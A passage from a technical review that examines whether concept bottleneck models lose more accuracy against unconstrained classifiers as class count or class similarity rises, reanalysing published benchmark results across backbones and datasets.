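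The sparse unconstrained model is therefore a weak baseline on CIFAR and Places365 but a strong one on CUB and ImageNet. When the CBM is more accurate, this may be because it can combine features before the sparsity limit applies, rather than because using concepts doesn't reduce accuracy.

### The same model on a single backbone

One way to separate the effect of the dataset from that of the backbone is to use the same backbone on every dataset. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (Du, Dou et al., 2025) retrained Label-free CBM on all five datasets with CLIP's ResNet-50, then with the stronger CLIP ViT-L/14. It kept the CBM at roughly 30 effective concepts per class, close to the original setting.

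With a common backbone, the CBM beat the sparse unconstrained model on all five datasets. On the ResNet-50, it led by 3.6 points on CUB and 9.0 on ImageNet, the two datasets where it had lost in 2023. Sparsity now lowered the unconstrained model's accuracy by 17.7 points on CUB and 16.1 on ImageNet, many times more than it had with backbones trained on the task. The backbones therefore probably caused the reversal in the 2023 results.

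The gap to the dense unconstrained model also changed. The next table gives it in percentage points, with the log-odds gap in brackets.

| Dataset | 2023 backbones | CLIP ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4 (0.22) | 2.4 (0.22) | 0.8 (0.36) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.0 (0.23) | 5.6 (0.25) | 5.0 (0.39) |
| CUB | 2.4 (0.13) | 14.1 (0.62) | 9.8 (0.63) |
| Places365 | 4.9 (0.20) | 4.4 (0.18) | 5.2 (0.21) |
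| ImageNet | 4.2 (0.22) | 7.1 (0.34) | 4.4 (0.30) |

CUB goes from the smallest log-odds gap to the largest when CLIP's ResNet-50 replaces the bird-trained backbone. The bird-trained backbone raised the unconstrained model's accuracy by 5.7 points over CLIP's ResNet-50, and the CBM's by 17.4 points. The CBM probably gained more because the bird-trained backbone already separates the species well enough that even rough concept scores can preserve the differences.

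These results fit the idea that subtle differences widen the gap, but CUB also has only about 30 training images per class, while the other four datasets have at least 500. Class count still doesn't predict the gap. Places365 has the smallest log-odds gap with both CLIP backbones, even though only ImageNet has more classes.

The unconstrained model was probably a linear classifier on the backbone's features, as in 2023, because its CIFAR accuracies, with and without sparsity, are all within one point of the 2023 figures. However, Du and colleagues describe it in one place as a projection from the concept layer, which would make it a kind of CBM.

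### How later papers use the 2023 results

Many comparisons repeat these numbers without the details that make them hard to interpret. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) copies the 2023 accuracies for four of the datasets and lists the backbone as "ResNet". That label covers three different networks, including the one trained on birds.

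They compare their CBM mainly with the sparse unconstrained model and conclude that it gives explanations without compromising accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it scores 69.50%, which is 11.2 points above the sparse model but 0.6 points below the dense one, so it has an accuracy gap only when compared with the dense model.

Xie and colleagues also trained their model with CLIP's ViT-B/16, and the results are another sign that the CUB backbone is unusual. Switching from a ResNet raised accuracy by 12.0 points on CIFAR-100, 7.4 on Places365 and 3.9 on ImageNet. On CUB, the newer, more general network did no better than the one it replaced, which was presumably still the small network trained on birds.

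Tapli and colleagues compare the 2023 results with those of their own CBM, which uses the much stronger Perception Encoder, on CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet. Their model reaches 54.64% on Places365, 11 points above Label-free CBM. With a ResNet-50, however, their method reaches only 35.44%, 8 points below Label-free CBM, so most of the apparent progress on that dataset comes from the backbone. The comparison shows what a modern CBM can achieve, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the bottleneck loses.

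The CUB numbers vary even between papers that agree on the other datasets. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports the same CIFAR accuracies as the 2023 paper for both Label-free CBM and the unconstrained model. Its CUB accuracies are higher, at 78.88% for Label-free CBM and 86.41% for the unconstrained model, and the gap between them is 7.5 points instead of 2.4.

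In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) got lower scores on CUB than the original papers did for three CBMs, including Label-free CBM. They attribute the difference to the larger concept sets in the original papers, which could contain up to ten thousand concepts. That may explain some of the results, but Label-free CBM used only 211 concepts on CUB, so its original score was probably due more to its backbone.

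*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan et al., 2026) takes its results for Label-free CBM from a later comparison by Zhao and colleagues rather than from the original 2023 paper. Its table lists 58.60% on CUB, almost 16 points below the 2023 figure, and 68.80% on CIFAR-100, 3.7 points above the 2023 figure for that dataset. Subtracting this CUB result from the unconstrained accuracy in the 2023 paper would give a gap of 18 points, more than seven times the original gap.

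## Does the gap follow class count across eleven datasets tested alike?

Subtracting accuracies reported in different papers can produce almost any gap, so a fair comparison needs one group to run all the models under the same conditions. Zhao and colleagues did this for nine CBMs and a linear probe on eleven datasets with 7 to 1,000 classes. All ten models use CLIP ResNet-50 features and the same training, development and test images.

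Using different backbones can reverse a comparison. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* reports that its CBM beats Label-free CBM by more than ten points on CUB, but with a ResNet-50 the same method scores 1.5 points lower than Label-free CBM. *AnyBottle* (2026) avoids the problem by training an unconstrained model on each CBM's backbone. It also warns that its accuracies for one earlier method, which it moved to a new backbone, aren't directly comparable to the published ones.

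The datasets still differ in more than class count, for example in how well CLIP's training data covers their subjects. The size of the concept set and the sparsity of the last layer also vary between methods.

### The average gap on each dataset

Eight of the nine CBMs are earlier methods, and the ninth is the researchers' own. Averaging the eight gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a typical CBM loses on each dataset. On CUB, for example, the probe scores 67.4%, and the eight gaps are 0.6, 8.8, 1.8, 0.8, 8.3, −0.6, 3.6 and 7.6 points, for an average of 3.9.

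The next table repeats this for every dataset, in order of class count. Three datasets are new here: Resisc45 (satellite images), DTD (textures) and UCF101 (human actions). The log-odds gap compares the probe with the average accuracy of the eight CBMs.

| Dataset | Classes | Linear probe | Average of eight CBMs | Gap, points | Smallest to largest gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
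| HAM10000 | 7 | 79.8% | 75.3% | 4.5 | −0.7 to 13.0 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.5% | 86.8% | 1.7 | −1.1 to 7.1 | 0.16 |
| Resisc45 | 45 | 85.4% | 83.4% | 2.0 | −0.3 to 4.3 | 0.15 |
| DTD | 47 | 71.8% | 70.3% | 1.5 | −2.7 to 7.4 | 0.07 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 42.5% | 39.1% | 3.4 | −3.1 to 6.3 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 1.0 to 7.5 | 0.13 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 82.7% | 80.6% | 2.1 | 0.4 to 5.0 | 0.14 |
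| UCF101 | 101 | 81.0% | 78.8% | 2.2 | −0.3 to 5.7 | 0.14 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 97.4% | 95.5% | 1.9 | 0.3 to 3.6 | 0.58 |
| CUB | 200 | 67.4% | 63.5% | 3.9 | −0.6 to 8.8 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 72.6% | 68.3% | 4.3 | −0.5 to 15.6 | 0.21 |

The two datasets with the most classes, ImageNet and CUB, have large gaps. But the largest gap is on HAM10000, which has only seven classes.

### The rank correlation

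To calculate the rank correlation, rank the datasets by class count and again by gap, with tied datasets sharing the average of their ranks. If d is the difference between a dataset's two ranks and n is the number of datasets, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

HAM10000 ranks first by class count and eleventh by gap, so its squared rank difference (d²) is 100. The other ten datasets add 65, for a total of 165. The rank correlation is therefore weak, at 1 − 6 × 165 / 1,320 = 0.25. Without HAM10000, re-ranking the other ten datasets lowers Σd² to 55 and raises the correlation to 1 − 6 × 55 / 990 = 0.67.

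So the answer depends on whether HAM10000 is included. Choosing which dataset to drop after seeing the results makes the higher correlation much less convincing. One reason to leave HAM10000 out is that pictures of skin lesions have little in common with photographs of cars or dogs. But the satellite images in Resisc45 are also unusual, and nobody would exclude that dataset, since it fits the trend. Dropping ImageNet instead of HAM10000 lowers the correlation to 0.12.

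Eleven datasets are too few to rule out much beyond a very strong relationship between class count and the gap. The correlation is 0.25, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 0.7, so the gap could shrink moderately or grow fairly strongly as class count rises. If class count had no effect, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur nearly half the time. Leaving out HAM10000 raises the correlation to 0.67 and lowers that probability to about 4%, but the 4% assumes that the exclusion was planned in advance.

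The eleven datasets also provide fewer useful comparisons than you might expect from their number. Five have between 100 and 102 classes, so class count can't explain why their gaps range from 1.9 points on Flowers-102 to 3.4 on FGVC-Aircraft. That spread is nearly half the range across all eleven. At the highest class counts, the trend relies on CUB and ImageNet alone.

The gap doesn't consistently grow with the subtlety of class differences either. It averages 3.15 points on the five fine-grained datasets and 2.42 on the other six, but Flowers-102 and Food-101 have smaller gaps than CIFAR-100.

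When the gap is measured in log-odds, its correlation with class count is about 0.2 across all eleven datasets and 0.5 without HAM10000. The change of measure matters most for Flowers-102, which has the third-smallest gap in points but by far the largest in log-odds. The probe misclassifies 2.6 of every hundred flowers and the average CBM misclassifies 4.5, about 75% more.

### The method often matters more than the dataset

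The average hides large differences between the methods. On ImageNet, one CBM beats the probe by 0.5 points and another trails it by 15.6. The next table gives each method's average gap over the eleven datasets, and the datasets where its gap is smallest and largest.

| Method | Source of the concepts | Average gap | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| LaBo | language model | 1.2 | 0.5 (DTD, Food-101, ImageNet) | 2.7 (HAM10000) |
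| Label-free CBM | language model | 4.1 | 0.9 (Resisc45) | 9.6 (HAM10000) |
| LM4CV | language model, five concepts per class | 4.0 | 1.0 (DTD) | 13.0 (HAM10000) |
| DN-CBM | sparse autoencoder | 0.0 | −2.7 (DTD) | 1.2 (CIFAR-100) |
| Res-CBM | general concept bank, extended step by step | 4.5 | 0.9 (CIFAR-10) | 8.3 (CUB) |
| VLG-CBM | language model, with concepts located in images | 0.4 | −3.1 (FGVC-Aircraft) | 6.9 (ImageNet) |
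| V2C-CBM | concepts matched to images, 50 per class | 2.1 | −0.4 (ImageNet) | 5.4 (FGVC-Aircraft) |
| DCBM | image regions grouped into 2,048 clusters | 5.7 | 1.7 (DTD) | 15.6 (ImageNet) |

DN-CBM (the DiscoverThenName model) and DCBM both discover concepts in images, but DN-CBM's average gap is almost exactly zero, while DCBM loses nearly six points on average.

No dataset gives every CBM its largest gap. ImageNet gives DCBM and VLG-CBM their largest gaps but V2C-CBM its smallest. The correlation between class count and the gap therefore depends on the method, from about −0.6 for LM4CV to 0.5 for DCBM. Testing only LM4CV could suggest that the gap shrinks with more classes, while testing only DCBM could suggest that it grows.

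On this backbone, the gap depends more on the method than on the dataset. Differences between the methods' averages account for 40% of the variation among all 88 gaps, and differences between the datasets' averages account for 11%. The remaining 49% comes from particular combinations of method and dataset, such as DCBM on ImageNet, and from random variation in training.

LM4CV's result on HAM10000 has a surprisingly large effect on the overall result. It trails the probe by 13.0 points there, with only 35 concepts because it uses five per class. Its accuracy is 66.8% with both this backbone and a much stronger one, which suggests that it learned little beyond the most common kind of lesion. Without LM4CV, the average gap on HAM10000 falls from 4.5 to 3.3 points, and the correlation across all eleven datasets rises from 0.25 to 0.54. Removing this one method out of eight has almost as large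 an effect as removing one of the eleven datasets.

### How PS-CBM shares concepts between classes

The ninth model, PS-CBM, is Zhao and colleagues' own. It beats the probe on all eleven datasets, by 0.3 points on Food-101 and by 4.5 on FGVC-Aircraft. Its average gap is −2.2 points.

The "PS" in PS-CBM stands for "partially shared". A CBM that generates a separate list of concepts for each class can include "a tail" three times, for dogs, cats and horses. A CBM that pools all its concepts avoids the duplicates, but gives every class access to many concepts unrelated to it. PS-CBM merges the duplicates and records which classes each concept belongs to.

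1. **Generate.** GPT-4o receives four varied images of each class with the class name and lists short visual features. It does this twice, and the researchers combine the lists.
2. **Filter.** CLIP scores every concept against the training images. A concept stays if its four best matches among images of its class have an average score above 0.20.
3. **Merge.** Each concept now has a long list of scores, one per image. The algorithm compares these lists using cosine similarity and treats two concepts as duplicates if the similarity exceeds a threshold between 0.9996 and 0.9999. It keeps the concept with the most duplicates, deletes those duplicates, and repeats until it has dealt with every concept. The concept it keeps takes over the deleted concepts' classes.
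4. **Limit.** Some concepts still belong to just one class. The method keeps at most a fixed number of these per class, between zero and eight depending on the dataset.
5. **Label.** An image gets a "yes" for a concept if its class is on the concept's list and CLIP's score is above 0.20. Otherwise it gets a "no".

On CIFAR-10, deer and horses share "hooves" and "long neck", cars and trucks share "headlights", and only birds have "a beak". The researchers then train one layer to predict the yes-or-no labels from the backbone's features, and a sparse last layer to predict the class from the resulting scores.

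Accuracy rises sharply when each class is allowed one concept of its own, and levels off after two. This fits the idea that shared concepts leave some classes too close together. However, a concept marked "yes" for only one class can also work as a second label for that class, whatever the concept is called.

### A score for accuracy and the number of concepts

Zhao and colleagues also propose a score that rewards accuracy and penalises large concept sets, called concept-efficient accuracy (CEA). If m is the number of concepts and k is the minimum number of yes-or-no concepts that could tell the classes apart, then:

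CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^0.25

For CIFAR-10, k is 4 and DN-CBM uses 8,192 concepts, so log₄ 8,192 is 6.5. Dividing DN-CBM's accuracy of 88.2% by the fourth root of 6.5, about 1.60, gives a score of 55.2. PS-CBM is only 1.6 points more accurate, at 89.8%, but scores 68.5, which implies that it used about 60 concepts.

CEA is useful for comparing CBMs on one dataset, but it can't show whether the accuracy gap grows with class count. The probe has no concepts, so it has no CEA to compare with. The penalty also shrinks as the number of classes rises. A model with 70% accuracy and 8,192 concepts would score 43.8 with 10 classes and 49.8 with 1,000.

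### What a negative gap says about the probe

PS-CBM's lead over the probe is odd because, if PS-CBM's concept layer is linear like Label-free CBM's, the probe could in principle learn the same classifier. In that case, the probe's lower accuracy must come from how it was trained.

One possible explanation is that the probe was poorly tuned. The appendix lists training settings for all nine CBMs but none for the probe. With the same backbone, Du and colleagues' unconstrained model reached about 71.0% on CUB, 3.6 points above the probe here and slightly above PS-CBM's 70.1%. The two groups may have prepared the images or features differently, but a stronger probe could turn PS-CBM's lead on CUB into a small deficit.

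The choice of unconstrained model also affects the gaps measured for earlier methods. Label-free CBM has a gap of 8.8 points on CUB in this comparison, while Du and colleagues report 14.1. About two thirds of that difference comes from using different unconstrained models.

PS-CBM may also learn from information that the probe never receives. The probe learns only from class labels, while PS-CBM's concept labels depend on the correct class, descriptions from GPT-4o, and image scores from a second CLIP network, ViT-B/16. This extra supervision could help PS-CBM classify new images more accurately, especially when there are few training images per class. A probe trained with the same supervision would be a fairer comparison, but the paper doesn't include one.

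VLG-CBM has a different advantage over the linear probe, which it beats on five datasets. The researchers gave its concept layer a hidden layer to make it more expressive and accurate, so the model can learn boundaries between classes that no linear probe can. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports that its CBM beats a linear probe, but that CBM trains an attention module that can use separate patches of the image, and the probe has no such module.

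In all these cases, the measured gap is the accuracy lost to the bottleneck minus the accuracy gained from everything else the CBM has and the probe lacks. If that gain varies between datasets, it could hide a real effect of class count or create a false one.

### The same comparison with a stronger backbone

Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole comparison with CLIP's ViT-L/14. The probe's accuracy rose on every dataset, including from 42.5% to 62.9% on FGVC-Aircraft and from 72.6% to 84.3% on ImageNet. The table shows, for each backbone, the average gap of the eight earlier methods and the gap of PS-CBM, in percentage points.

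| Dataset | Classes | Eight CBMs, ResNet-50 | Eight CBMs, ViT-L/14 | PS-CBM, ResNet-50 | PS-CBM, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HAM10000 | 7 | 4.5 | 4.4 | −3.6 | −1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −1.3 | 0.1 |
| Resisc45 | 45 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| DTD | 47 | 1.5 | 3.1 | −3.3 | −1.0 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 3.4 | 4.7 | −4.5 | −2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.8 | 1.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 |
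| Food-101 | 101 | 2.1 | 1.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| UCF101 | 101 | 2.2 | 0.9 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 1.9 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| CUB | 200 | 3.9 | 4.0 | −2.7 | −0.8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.9 | −1.4 | −0.2 |

Ranking the datasets by gap gives only partly the same order with the two backbones (rank correlation 0.63). The gaps on HAM10000, CUB and FGVC-Aircraft stay large with the stronger backbone, and those on CUB and FGVC-Aircraft grow slightly. ImageNet goes from the second largest gap to the fifth, and DTD goes from the smallest to the fourth largest.

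The link with class count almost disappears.

| Backbone and measure | Correlation, all eleven datasets | Without HAM10000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, percentage points | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, log-odds | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| ViT-L/14, percentage points | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| ViT-L/14, log-odds | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The correlation between class count and accuracy gap falls from 0.67 to 0.18 when the backbone changes, mainly because the gaps on ImageNet and Flowers-102, two of the datasets with the most classes, shrink while the gap on DTD grows. If having more classes generally widened the gap, the correlation should have persisted with the other backbone.

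With ViT-L/14, the method no longer explains more of the variation in the gap than the dataset does. Dataset averages account for 29% of the variation and method averages for 23%, while particular combinations of method and dataset still account for nearly half. On ImageNet, DN-CBM was the best of the earlier methods with the weaker backbone, but with ViT-L/14 it trails the probe by 5.2 points, while LM4CV goes from 3.0 points behind the probe to 0.4 points ahead.

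PS-CBM's average lead over the probe falls from 2.2 points to 0.6, and it narrowly loses to the probe on CIFAR-10 and Food-101. The smaller lead would make sense if part of the original lead came from the second CLIP network, ViT-B/16. That network is stronger than ResNet-50 but weaker than ViT-L/14, so its scores would add less to the larger backbone's features.

### One group ran every model

Running all the models in one study makes the results comparable, but one method's developers also tuned its eight competitors. They searched for good settings for Label-free CBM, including the strength of the penalty that makes its last layer sparse, and adjusted the others to varying degrees. Weak tuning of a competitor would inflate its gap, and would distort the correlation if the tuning was worse on some datasets than on others.

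*Concepts from Representations* allows a partial check because it reports accuracies for three of the earlier methods with ViT-L/14 on the same datasets. Its LaBo accuracies are within about 0.3 points of those from Zhao and colleagues on ten of the eleven datasets. On CUB, however, Zhao and colleagues report accuracies 3.5 points lower for Res-CBM and 2.3 points lower for V2C-CBM. Using the higher figures would cut the average gap on CUB from 4.0 to 3.3 points. Their V2C-CBM accuracy is also 2.8 points lower on FGVC-Aircraft, so the reruns may account for part of the large gaps on these two datasets.

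Random variation in training is probably a smaller problem. The researchers trained their model and two others five times each on CIFAR-10, Flowers-102 and Food-101, and the standard deviations were all below 0.2 points. That is still enough to matter for the closest results, such as Food-101, where PS-CBM averaged 82.8% over the five runs, only 0.1 points above the probe.

The paper's summary table isn't reliable, though. Zhao and colleagues give average accuracies of 72.8% for LaBo and 77.3% for DN-CBM with the ResNet-50, but their results for the individual datasets average 75.1% and 76.3%. So PS-CBM leads DN-CBM, the next-best CBM, by about 2.1 points rather than the 1.0 they report.

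*Concepts from Representations* reports probe accuracies from LaBo's authors that are up to 1.7 points higher than those of Zhao and colleagues. PS-CBM with ViT-L/14 beats these higher probe accuracies on five datasets, compared with nine when Zhao and colleagues' probes are used.

Averaging the gaps of LaBo, Res-CBM and V2C-CBM in that paper (it has no UCF101 result for V2C-CBM) gives a second estimate of the link with class count. The correlation is about −0.4, so the gap tends to be smaller on datasets with more classes. The three methods lose an average of 0.2 points on ImageNet, compared with 5.1 on FGVC-Aircraft, which has a tenth as many classes.

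## What happens when only the number of classes or only their similarity changes?

Suppose a researcher trains the same CBM on 50 ImageNet classes, then on 200, then on all 1,000. A growing accuracy gap would suggest that class count is the cause only if nothing else changed. The images would have to come from one source, with the same number per class, and the CBM and the standard model it is compared with would need the same backbone throughout.

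The number of images per class matters because extra images help the unconstrained model more than the bottleneck model, as LaBo's comparison with a linear probe showed. The images can also affect the concepts themselves. DCBM cuts its concepts out of a small number of images per class, and its accuracy mostly rose as this number went from 5 to 50 (*DCBM*, 2024).

The number of concepts is harder to control, because the total and the number per class can't both stay the same when the number of classes changes. A total of 100 concepts gives ten per class for 10 classes but only one per class for 100. Letting the total grow with the number of classes can hide a real effect of class count, because a larger bottleneck can itself narrow the accuracy gap. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the concepts with random directions in the feature space, which mean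 nothing to a person. On CIFAR-100, the gap still closed as the number of directions grew, and CBMs with ordinary concept lists did about as well as those with the same number of random directions.

*Concepts from Representations* suggests that this choice matters less than it seems. Its method's accuracy almost levelled off at 300 concepts, and the paper concludes that the number of classes doesn't affect how large a bottleneck a task needs. But that analysis averages accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB, which could hide a dataset that needed more concepts. The safest design would be to run the experiment twice, once with a fixed total and once with a fixed number per class, and to let every class use the same number of concepts in the last layer.

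Even this design wouldn't isolate the number of classes, because drawing more classes from the same source also brings in classes that are harder to tell apart. Suppose every ImageNet class has exactly one near-twin among the other 999. In a random set of 50 classes, the chance that a given class's near-twin is also in the set is 49/999, or about 5%. It rises to about 20% with 200 classes and 100% with all 1,000. To vary only the number, the researcher would have to choose the classes so that each one was as similar to its closest match in a large set as in a small one.

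### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

The usual evidence that the number of classes affects the accuracy gap comes from comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. Both datasets have 50,000 small training images, and most papers use the same backbone for both.

Label-free CBM's gap roughly doubles over this step, from 2.4 to 5.0 points. Post-hoc CBM's gap also grows. This model represents each concept as a direction in the backbone's feature space and scores an image by how far its features extend in that direction. The direction can come from a linear classifier trained to separate 50 images labelled as having the concept from 50 labelled as lacking it, or from CLIP's encoding of a phrase. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested both versions in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*.

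| CBM | CIFAR-10, points | CIFAR-100, points | CIFAR-10, log-odds | CIFAR-100, log-odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Label-free CBM | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Post-hoc CBM, CLIP concepts | 5.5 | 10.1 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Post-hoc CBM, labelled concepts | 11.1 | 18.1 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The gap grows by 60 to 110% in percentage points but hardly changes in log-odds. Each bottleneck cuts the odds of a correct answer by about the same factor on both datasets, and the gap in percentage points grows because every model is less accurate on CIFAR-100.

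The gaps of 4.3 and 14.1 points given earlier for Post-hoc CBM with CLIP concepts are based on accuracies that Oikarinen and colleagues quote, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56.0% on CIFAR-100. "Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" itself reports 83.3% and 60.0%, so the quoted figures may come from an earlier version of the paper. The only clear sign that this model's bottleneck works less well with 100 classes is the rise in the log-odds gap from 0.37 to 0.61, which depends on the quoted figures.

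The eight earlier methods that Zhao and colleagues tested with CLIP's ResNet-50 show a similar pattern. The gap rises for six and falls for two when measured in percentage points, but rises for only four when measured in log-odds and falls for the other four. LM4CV has the largest fall, from 7.1 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.9 on CIFAR-100, probably because it uses five concepts per class, which gives it only 50 concepts on CIFAR-10 but 500 on CIFAR-100.

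CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also differ in ways other than the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class, and its classes are more similar because they come from 20 broad groups of five. The concept sets differ too. Label-free CBM uses 128 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 824 for CIFAR-100, so the number per class falls from 12.8 to 8.2. Post-hoc CBM uses 206 CLIP concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100, a drop from 20.6 per class to 5.3.

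Label-free CBM's sparse last layer also complicates the comparison because it limits each class to about 30 concepts, which is about a quarter of the concepts on CIFAR-10 but only 4% on CIFAR-100. This limit reduces accuracy more on CIFAR-100, and the difference accounts for about two thirds of the growth in the model's gap.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the loss on CIFAR-100 to similarity rather than class count. They suggest that their 170 labelled concepts, which include objects, textures and settings, can't separate its finer-grained classes. Two results support the idea that the concepts are the problem. Switching to the 527 CLIP concepts cut the gap from 18.1 to 10.1 points, although the new set was also three times as large. Then adding a second classifier that could use the backbone's features directly cut the gap to 1.0 point, so the features evidently held most of the missing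 information. Neither result shows whether the concepts failed because there were 100 classes or because some classes were alike.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found a gap of 2.4 points on the 200 bird species of CUB, smaller than either of their CIFAR-10 gaps. The CUB model used 112 expert concepts and a backbone trained on birds, so this comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

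### Adding classes from a single source

A better experiment uses increasingly large subsets of one dataset. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) did this by training their model, BotCL, on the first n classes of CUB and of ImageNet. They kept the bottleneck at 50 concepts and tested both a small and a large ResNet.

BotCL learns its 50 concepts from the images. Each concept is a vector that the model compares with every region of an image, producing a map of where the concept appears. The model adds up the map and converts the total to a score between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A single linear layer then predicts the class from the 50 scores. During training, one penalty pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Another uses the class labels to make scores similar for images of the same class and dissimilar for images of different classes. In effect,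 training pushes each class towards a list of yes-or-no answers that differs from the other classes' lists in many places.

With fewer than 200 classes, BotCL was about as accurate as the unconstrained model on both datasets. With more than 200, it was less accurate, though only ImageNet has enough classes to test this. This is the most direct evidence that adding classes can widen the gap. Having only 50 concepts doesn't explain the wider gap, since even 10 are enough to give each of 1,000 classes a different combination.

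However, the number of concepts per class fell as the number of classes rose, from 1 with 50 classes to 0.25 with 200. Adding concepts along with classes might have avoided the drop. The order of the classes is also a problem, because ImageNet's standard order puts related classes next to each other, and roughly the 150th to the 270th are all dog breeds. If the subsets followed that order, the first 70 or so classes after the 200th were all dogs. The drop could therefore be due to the number of classes, their similarity or the shortage of concepts.

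### Two hundred classes of two kinds

The same paper also allows a comparison with the class count held constant, because Wang and colleagues trained several concept-based models on both the 200 bird species of CUB and the first 200 classes of ImageNet. The unconstrained model, a ResNet-18 with a linear classifier, correctly classified 73.1% of the CUB images and 78.6% of the ImageNet images. The table gives each model's gap in percentage points.

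| Model | How it finds concepts | 200 bird species | 200 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BotCL | from class labels, as above | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| ProtoPNet | by comparing features with learned examples | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| BotCL, second version | by reconstructing the image | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| SENN | by reconstructing the image | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| k-means | by grouping features | 66.8 | 35.9 |
| PCA | by finding the main directions of variation | 68.7 | 64.7 |

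The first four models learn their concepts while they learn the task, and none of them has a larger gap on the birds. The k-means and PCA versions find their concepts separately from the classification task, and both have larger gaps on the birds. The increase is large for k-means, which identified 42.7% of the ImageNet images but only 6.3% of the birds.

A plausible explanation is that the largest differences among bird photographs, such as pose and background, have little to do with species. An algorithm that extracts only common patterns would find those first and miss the shape of a bill. A model that adjusts its concepts to the task can focus on the small differences that distinguish species. If so, subtle distinctions widen the gap mainly when the concepts are not derived from the task, as with a general list of phrases.

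The comparison is far from perfect because CUB has many fewer training images per class than ImageNet, which could explain some of the failure on birds. The two sets may also be closer in subtlety than they seem, since the first 200 ImageNet classes in the standard order are all animals, and about a quarter are dog breeds.

### Ten dog breeds and ten unrelated things

*AnyBottle* comes closest to changing only the similarity of the classes. It compares Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes such as chainsaws and golf balls, with a set of ten dog breeds. The breeds include three retrievers, the Siberian husky and the similar-looking Eskimo dog. It also uses a set of 15 machine classes, mostly vehicles, and a mixed set of ten animal and ten machine classes. All the images come from ImageNet, and the same backbone processes them.

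AnyBottle doesn't fix the number of concepts in advance. It starts with the 8,192 entries of a sparse autoencoder and selects a few by comparing the bottleneck with a "teacher", a small, unconstrained two-layer network trained on the backbone's features. Each round of selection has five steps.

1. **Find what is missing.** Fit the teacher's outputs as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the concepts selected so far. The part that the sum can't reproduce is the residual, R.
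2. **Find the worst images.** Take the 200 images with the largest residuals.
3. **Find the blind spots.** In each of these images, look for the patches that influence the teacher's answer but not the bottleneck's.
4. **Score the candidates.** Shortlist up to 30 concepts that are active in those patches. If c is the list of a concept's activations across all images, its score is ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖.
5. **Add the best one.** Retrain the last layer with the highest-scoring concept included.

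The division in step 4 lowers the scores of concepts that are active on every image. Suppose four images have residuals of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 for one class. A concept with an activation of 1 on the first two images and 0 on the others scores 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, while one with an activation of 1 on all four scores 1/2 = 0.5. On Imagenette, the eleventh round added a concept for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

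Selection stops when the bottleneck comes within 0.1 points of the teacher on validation images, or when further rounds no longer help. A harder task could therefore lead to a larger gap, more concepts or both. The table gives the number of concepts and the accuracy gap for three versions of the model. The first two use an autoencoder adapted to each task, and the third uses a general one.

| Set | Classes | Graded scores | Yes-or-no scores | Graded scores, general autoencoder |
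|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 concepts, −0.3 | 90 concepts, −0.1 | 81 concepts, 0.1 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 concepts, 1.8 | 89 concepts, −0.3 | 36 concepts, 1.4 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 concepts, −0.3 | 141 concepts, 0.9 | 182 concepts, −0.4 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 concepts, 0.3 | 79 concepts, 1.2 | 58 concepts, 0.5 |

With graded scores, the dog breeds need almost the same number of concepts as the unrelated classes in Imagenette, but the bottleneck loses 1.8 points of accuracy on the dog breeds and none on Imagenette. With yes-or-no scores, the two sets need the same number of concepts, and the bottleneck no longer loses accuracy on the dog breeds.

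Having too few concepts doesn't seem to explain the loss with graded scores. When the researchers replaced the scoring step with random selection, the model ended up with about 129 concepts for the dogs and still lost 1.4 points. The loss appeared only on the test images. On the validation dogs, the bottleneck matched the teacher, so there was little reason to select more concepts. ImageNet has 50 official test images per class (its validation set), so 1.8 points is nine dogs out of 500. The paper's margin of ±0.3 points covers variation between training runs, but not variation from which 500 dogs were in the test.

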